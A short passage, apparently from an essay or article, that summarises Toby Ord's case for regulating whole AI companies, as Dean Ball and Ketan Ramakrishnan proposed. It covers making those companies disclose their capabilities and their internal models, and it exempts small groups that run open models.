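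Ord also sees a case for regulating whole companies, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed, and for requiring them to disclose their current capabilities and their plans to improve them. A company would then have to report an internal model regardless of how it had divided compute between training and inference. These duties would not apply to a small group that downloads an open model and runs it for a long time on a few questions.
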